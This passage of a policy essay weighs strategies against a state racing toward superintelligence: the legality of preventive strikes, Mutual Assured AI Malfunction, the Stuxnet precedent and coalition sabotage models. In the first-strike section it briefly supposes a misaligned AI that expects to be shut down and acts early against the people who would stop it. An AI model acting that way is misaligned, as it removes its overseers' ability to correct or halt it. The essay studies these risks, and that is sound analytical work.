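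Rendall and colleagues warn that racing in secret makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Secrecy would also make it harder for the coalition to tell a weapons project from a commercial one. A risk-averse coalition that can't see inside the holdout's laboratories may assign a higher chance to breakout, which brings it closer to attacking. Inspections can reduce the coalition's suspicion when the holdout has nothing to hide, but they can also give the coalition a list of targets. A holdout that fears attack will therefore want some assurance about how the coalition will use what the inspectors learn.

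The holdout could protect its data centers instead of hiding them. Clark quotes RAND's advice to build "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that no attack on a few sites could stop the work. This would make a coalition strike less effective and perhaps less tempting, but it would also make containment harder. The coalition could protect its own data centers the same way, which would give the holdout less to gain by striking first. Katzke and Futerman note that preventing theft can conflict with surviving an attack, because tight security tends to concentrate a project in a few places, where one attack can destroy it.

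It might also attack first. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works through the same logic as a growing rival, because a state that decides to wait hands the advantage to its enemy. If attacking raises a side's chance of winning by f and being attacked lowers it by f, no peaceful division satisfies both sides when

2f(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 10% of the total, an f of six percentage points is enough. Each side may then attack only because it expects the other to. Rendall and colleagues see the same problem between people and a misaligned AI. People might want to shut the AI down before it grew too strong, and the AI might expect this and act early, even if both would have preferred to cooperate.

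*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than threats of preventive war. This approach would suit a frightened holdout but would not stop an expansionist one. Since the coalition often can't tell which kind it faces, its best measures are those that help in both cases, such as protecting its own forces and limiting how fast power can shift. Advocates of standing threats of sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), have to show that such threats do not produce the haste and secrecy described here.

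### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force against a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, however dangerous the model is.

Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". That standard could cover a preemptive strike, but it would not cover a preventive one against a project that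 might give the holdout an advantage next year.

The best legal precedent is Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. Israel claimed self-defense, saying it had to act before the reactor started operating. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The United States later tried to stretch the definition of imminence in its 2002 National Security Strategy, but the change did not win general acceptance. In 2004 a panel of experts advising the UN secretary-general concluded that a state facing a non-imminent threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

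The coalition's best argument would be that once the holdout has superintelligence, it is too late to defend against it. Some lawyers think an attack can count as imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. Even on this view, the coalition would need evidence that the holdout intended to attack, not just that it could. An 11% chance of breakout, the threshold in the earlier example, would fall far short of that standard.

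Other legal excuses look no better. A state may take countermeasures against a rival that has broken its obligations, but these cannot lawfully involve force, and no treaty currently forbids building superintelligence. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. A treaty could make racing unlawful for its members, but it would not bind a holdout. Members also could not give themselves a right to bomb outsiders, because the UN Charter takes precedence over other agreements.

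The law on cyber sabotage is less clear. The *Tallinn Manual*, an independent expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats such an operation as a use of force if its effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. A hack that burned down a data center would probably qualify. Corrupting a training run without breaking anything might not, though it could still violate the holdout's sovereignty. This gives the coalition a legal reason, as well as a military one, to prefer quiet sabotage to missiles.

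The Security Council could authorize a strike that would otherwise be illegal, but any of its five permanent members could veto it. The United States or China could therefore block action against itself, while a small state would need a permanent member to veto it on its behalf. A coalition government could shut down a company in its own country under domestic law, without the Council's authorization.

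Even if the coalition had a lawful basis to strike, the law of armed conflict would allow it to attack only military objectives and would forbid attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians. A data center that trains an AI for the holdout's army may be a legitimate target, but the same building might also run hospital records, payments and emergency calls. The coalition would have to weigh the harm from losing those services before attacking.

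## Standing threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

The coalition could announce in advance that it will disrupt any bid for dominance, rather than decide whether to strike during a crisis. If a holdout believed the threat, it might never begin. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

### How the proposal works

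Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. If the rival controls it, the rival may be able to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, the AI may threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. They therefore expect major powers to disable such a project before it succeeds, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says this could be the default, and that states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology.

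In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI projects are currently easy to disrupt. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most developers have poor security, and only a few companies supply the hardware.

States would begin with espionage. If they saw a dangerous project, they would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder responses gives the rival a chance to back down and shows it how seriously others take the matter.

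Frightened states might escalate too quickly or attack the wrong project, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to make the arrangement more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They would also avoid protecting their projects so well that rivals could not stop them. In the most cooperative version, states would share an off-switch.

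The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each state tolerated its rival's nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate if the rival used them. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to stop its rival from getting the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, though by the distinction drawn earlier it is prevention.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven features that made mutual assured destruction (MAD) effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, can be seen coming, and is easy to attribute. The victim can still retaliate after the attack, and its retaliation will almost certainly succeed. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. According to the paper, AI sabotage clearly lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

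Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these tests apply only to threats of retaliation. A saboteur does not have to survive an attack first, and sabotage can discourage a racer even if nobody can prove who did it. This answers the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike, but not the others. To contain a holdout, the coalition would still have to notice the project in time, know what justifies an attack, set the project back far enough and keep the conflict limited.

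### Noticing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that spies can measure a rival's progress well enough. Chips and data centers are the easiest to watch, but new algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials and many AI developers in January 2025 because it needed much less hardware than comparable American models. A government that watched only hardware could miss a breakthrough. It could also mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for dominance when the chips were meant for a national cloud service.

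Arnold adds that intelligence agencies would have to monitor many laboratories at once, and that a racing state could spread false information about its progress. Spying might itself provoke a crisis, because a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis calls this circular. States are supposed to gain access to a rival's laboratories by threatening sabotage, but without that access they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks states might have to threaten something easier to see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI. He considers such threats unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist this kind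 of blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a standing policy of sabotage makes each mistake more dangerous. A state that wrongly believes its rival is close to superintelligence might speed up its own work or propose talks, but under MAIM it has also promised to attack.

The coalition also has to act fast enough. An attack comes in time only if

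detection + decision + attack < time from the danger line to breakout

where each term is a length of time. If the coalition needs three months to confirm what it is seeing, two to agree on a response and one to carry it out, it can stop a project that is a year from breakout but not one that is six weeks away. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Abecassis thinks the last stage could go too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond.

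### Deciding what crosses the line

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of intolerable conduct is an "intelligence recursion", in which a very large number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. Critics object that a developer can move toward this gradually, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. If AI does 60% of the research this year and 70% next year, no single step looks like grounds for an attack.

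The line is also close to the danger. AI programmers writing ordinary software could switch to AI research with little outward change. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they keep improving models after training, so a foreign government can hardly expect to predict better. Abecassis recommends drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can observe. He later co-wrote the draft treaty that would confine clusters of more than 16 H100s to declared sites. An early line gives more warning but delays much of the wealth that makes a settlement attractive.

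Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, yet the uncertainty still restrains it. Early, mild sabotage could also show a rival where the line is.

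A sabotage threat with an unclear red line works best on an actor that wants to stay well away from that line. A risk-averse state might slow down as soon as it suspected that others were alarmed, but a determined racer would probably use the uncertainty to get as far as it could.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions whether there will ever be a decisive moment. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If he is right, the coalition may never see a moment that justifies an attack, but the holdout may also never gain enough of a lead to overpower everyone else.

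### What Stuxnet did to Iran

Stuxnet is the best-studied case of cyber sabotage against a strategic program. The American and Israeli malware damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The Christian Science Monitor reported that international inspectors counted 8,692 centrifuges installed there in November 2009, and that Iran had shut down about 1,000 of them by February 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond inferred in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that these machines had broken, and thought Stuxnet could be the reason.

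The loss came to about 11% of the plant's centrifuges. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* puts the normal failure rate of Iran's model at about 10% a year, so Natanz would have lost nearly 900 machines in a normal year. Stuxnet seems to have caused roughly a year's worth of normal losses in a few months.

Iran soon brought in hundreds of replacement centrifuges, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011). By February 2011, a year after inspectors noticed the losses, the plant was making about 90 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, calculated from the inspectors' data that this was 60% more than in 2009. The Cato Institute puts Iran's stockpile at 839 kilograms in 2008 and 8,271 in 2013.

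Rising production does not prove that Stuxnet failed, because production might have risen faster without it. USIP reports that Natanz was making much less uranium than expected and that only about 60% of its installed centrifuges were enriching. Albright and his co-authors called the attack's effect "significant", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), although it did not stop Iran from adding to its stockpile. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Barzashka found the evidence of damage circumstantial and thought that Iran might even have gained on balance. Even on the more favorable reading, sabotage only slowed the program's expansion.

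A similar attack would delay an AI project only briefly. If chip sales follow the trend used earlier, a holdout that lost 11% of its chips could replace them in about six weeks. Sabotaging a training run might cause an even shorter delay, because developers track a model's performance closely and can go back to an earlier saved version.

The comparison with Iran may understate how effective sabotage would be against an AI project, though. Iran could replace its centrifuges despite sanctions, but few states could replace advanced chips if the coalition cut off the supply. Small delays also matter more in a fast race, provided that the coalition keeps developing its own AI.

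### How much delay is enough

Repeated cyberattacks may achieve what a single attack cannot. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes a dispute on this point between Lennart Maschmeyer and Jason Healey. Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations are usually too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much use, because improving speed, strength or reliability tends to worsen the other two. Healey replies that this argument overlooks attacks on many systems at once and the cumulative effect of a long campaign.

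Suppose a holdout's project needs 12 months of work and the coalition sabotages it every three months. If each attack destroys one month of progress, the project finishes in 17 months. If each destroys two months, it takes 30, and if each destroys three, it never finishes. Small improvements in attack or defense can therefore change the delay greatly when each attack destroys nearly as much as the holdout can build before the next one.

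Abecassis has taken part in war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides usually kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted development, though he acknowledged that the sample was small.

The threat of sabotage might also fail to deter a holdout, even if sabotage would reliably stop its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its program whether it gives the program up or rivals destroy it. So it may think it has little to lose by trying.

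The earlier test for racing makes this exact. Let q be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and p the holdout's chance of winning if it doesn't. Let u(left) be the value of what the holdout keeps after its project has been stopped. It races if

(1 − q)·[p·u(win) + (1 − p)·u(lose)] + q·u(left) > u(share)

If the coalition sabotages the project and then honors its original offer, u(left) equals u(share) and q no longer affects the holdout's choice. Sabotage may then stop the holdout, but it doesn't deter the holdout from trying. The table uses the earlier numbers (total resources of 1,000, an offer of 500 and 1 left for a loser) to compare a coalition that renews its offer after sabotage with one that cuts it to 400.

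| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Risk-neutral, offer renewed | Risk-neutral, offer cut to 400 | Log utility, offer renewed | Log utility, offer cut to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 93% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% | Never races |
| 90% | 50% | Never races | 90% | Never races |

Each figure is the chance of winning above which the holdout would race. A modest penalty deters even a risk-neutral holdout if sabotage nearly always works, but does little if it works half the time. Abecassis fears that states would make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening much wider attacks, which carry a higher risk of war. The coalition could first try cutting the holdout's share. That is less dangerous, but it works only if the holdout believes both the original offer and the cut.

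An expansionist sees no difference between 500, 400 and defeat, so it races unless sabotage is certain to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even if the expansionist races. The racer has to spend resources protecting its project, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores repeated warnings, other states also learn what kind of actor they face. These benefits only slow an expansionist down, so the coalition still needs a way to stop it.

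### Keeping the conflict limited

Fear of retaliation can deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might choose to risk American domination rather than a nuclear war.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that either country could carry out the most severe threats by conventional means. According to Mazarr's later summary, destroying a rival's AI industry would mean hitting hundreds of targets in its homeland, which neither country could do without nuclear weapons. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to study the other with near-paranoid intensity, and they warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

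Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis have argued that hacking can instead relieve pressure, because it lets a government respond to a threat without sending bombers. Stuxnet gave President George W. Bush an alternative to backing an Israeli air raid or relying on negotiations that might fail. But it did not settle the conflict. Aanonsen notes that Iran reportedly made offensive hacking a priority afterward, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

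Hendrycks and Khoja think responses that escalate in steps would keep conflicts over sabotage under control, since each side could negotiate before the next step. They add that threatening sabotage is self-defense against a rival seeking total power, and that governments will come to see it that way as they understand the stakes. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, for now, people regard training AI as normal business and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable.

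Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the racer and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three happen is about 25%.

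Delaney expects the United States to back down largely because it is risk-averse and could live with a world it shares with China. A holdout that has already refused a settlement is less likely to think this way. If its chance of backing down were 20% instead of 60%, the total probability would fall to about 8%.

### Many saboteurs, one holdout

MAIM assumes two rivals that can each disrupt the other, so each has a reason to restrain itself. A coalition facing one holdout is closer to a proposal that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made in *Time* in 2023, in which countries that had agreed to halt their own frontier AI development would be willing to destroy an outsider's data center by airstrike. Delaney warns that sabotaging a rival while racing ahead would probably provoke it to escalate, so a coalition that kept building its own superintelligence would find it harder to persuade a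 frightened holdout to stop.

More saboteurs raise the chance that one succeeds. If each of ten members has an independent 30% chance of setting the project back far enough, the chance that at least one does is 97%. If they all rely on the same weakness in the holdout's security, that chance may still be only 30%. One careless attempt could also lead the holdout to fix the weakness before anyone else can use it.

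Spreading the blame should also make sabotage safer for each member. A holdout that suspects ten governments cannot easily punish the right one, and attacking all ten would be reckless. This protection is strongest for covert operations, since everyone would know which country had launched a missile strike. But a nuclear-armed holdout might retaliate without proof against the member it considered the leader.

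The same safety in numbers can lead each member to wait for another to act. Suppose stopping the holdout is worth five times as much to each member as the cost of doing it, and the members decide separately. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In its symmetric equilibrium, the chance that nobody acts is

(c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

where N is the number of members, c the cost to the member that acts and b the benefit to each. With two members it is 4%, and with ten it is 17%. The coalition can avoid this by deciding in advance which members will act, but then it loses some of its ability to spread the blame.

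Members may also disagree about whether the holdout is attempting a breakout. Suppose each of ten members has a 60% chance of recognizing a real attempt and a 5% chance of seeing one where none exists.

| Members that must agree before an attack | Chance of attacking a real breakout attempt | Chance of attacking a harmless project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99% | 40% |
| 3 | 99% | 1% |
| 6 | 63% | Almost none |
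| 10 | 0.6% | Almost none |

Letting any member attack on its own judgment produces the unilateralist's curse described earlier, while requiring unanimity makes the threat nearly worthless. Requiring three votes would be a good compromise. In practice, the three-vote rule would be less accurate than it looks because members would rely on shared intelligence. Members that trade heavily with the holdout might also refuse to acknowledge a breakout attempt they had seen. And a coalition can't stop a member with its own cyber forces from ignoring the vote.

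### Hardened sites and surviving knowledge

MAIM works only while projects remain vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly worry that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

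By 2026 American policy researchers were mostly recommending better protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says developers can already use proven technology to build AI inference sites that would resist the most capable states. ARI (2026) wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, which would give rivals less reason to launch them.

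Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse and protect its data centers in case China breaks its promise. He argues that mutual assured destruction kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on each side being able to cripple the other's AI.

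A holdout could resist MAIM in the ways Wildeford and Delaney describe for a country, by hardening its sites, concealing its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. One defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, accepts that this strategy is plausible though destabilizing, and suggests that others could threaten to attack a large underground data center while it is still under construction, which would mean attacking before there was any dangerous AI inside.

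Dispersal also makes the coalition's task harder. The coalition has to locate about 95% of the holdout's computing power to destroy 90% of it, if its attacks disable 95% of what they target. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that choosing where to build frontier data centers is becoming a strategic decision. A holdout with data centers in several countries would force the coalition to choose between leaving some sites alone and violating other states' territory.

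Destroying chips also leaves the holdout's knowledge intact. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, a holdout that lost nine tenths of its compute could make up the loss in about 2.1 years without buying new chips. Recovery would probably take somewhat longer, since researchers need chips to test ideas. But if the decisive advance were an algorithm that a small team could run on modest hardware, the coalition might have no useful target to bomb.

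A holdout could also accept the risk of sabotage. It might expect to lose several data centers and build spares, or hope to finish before the coalition agreed to act. Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to block any attack. A nuclear-armed holdout could answer each act of sabotage with one of its own and challenge the coalition to escalate further. As in Fearon's auction, a risk-averse coalition would then be at a disadvantage.
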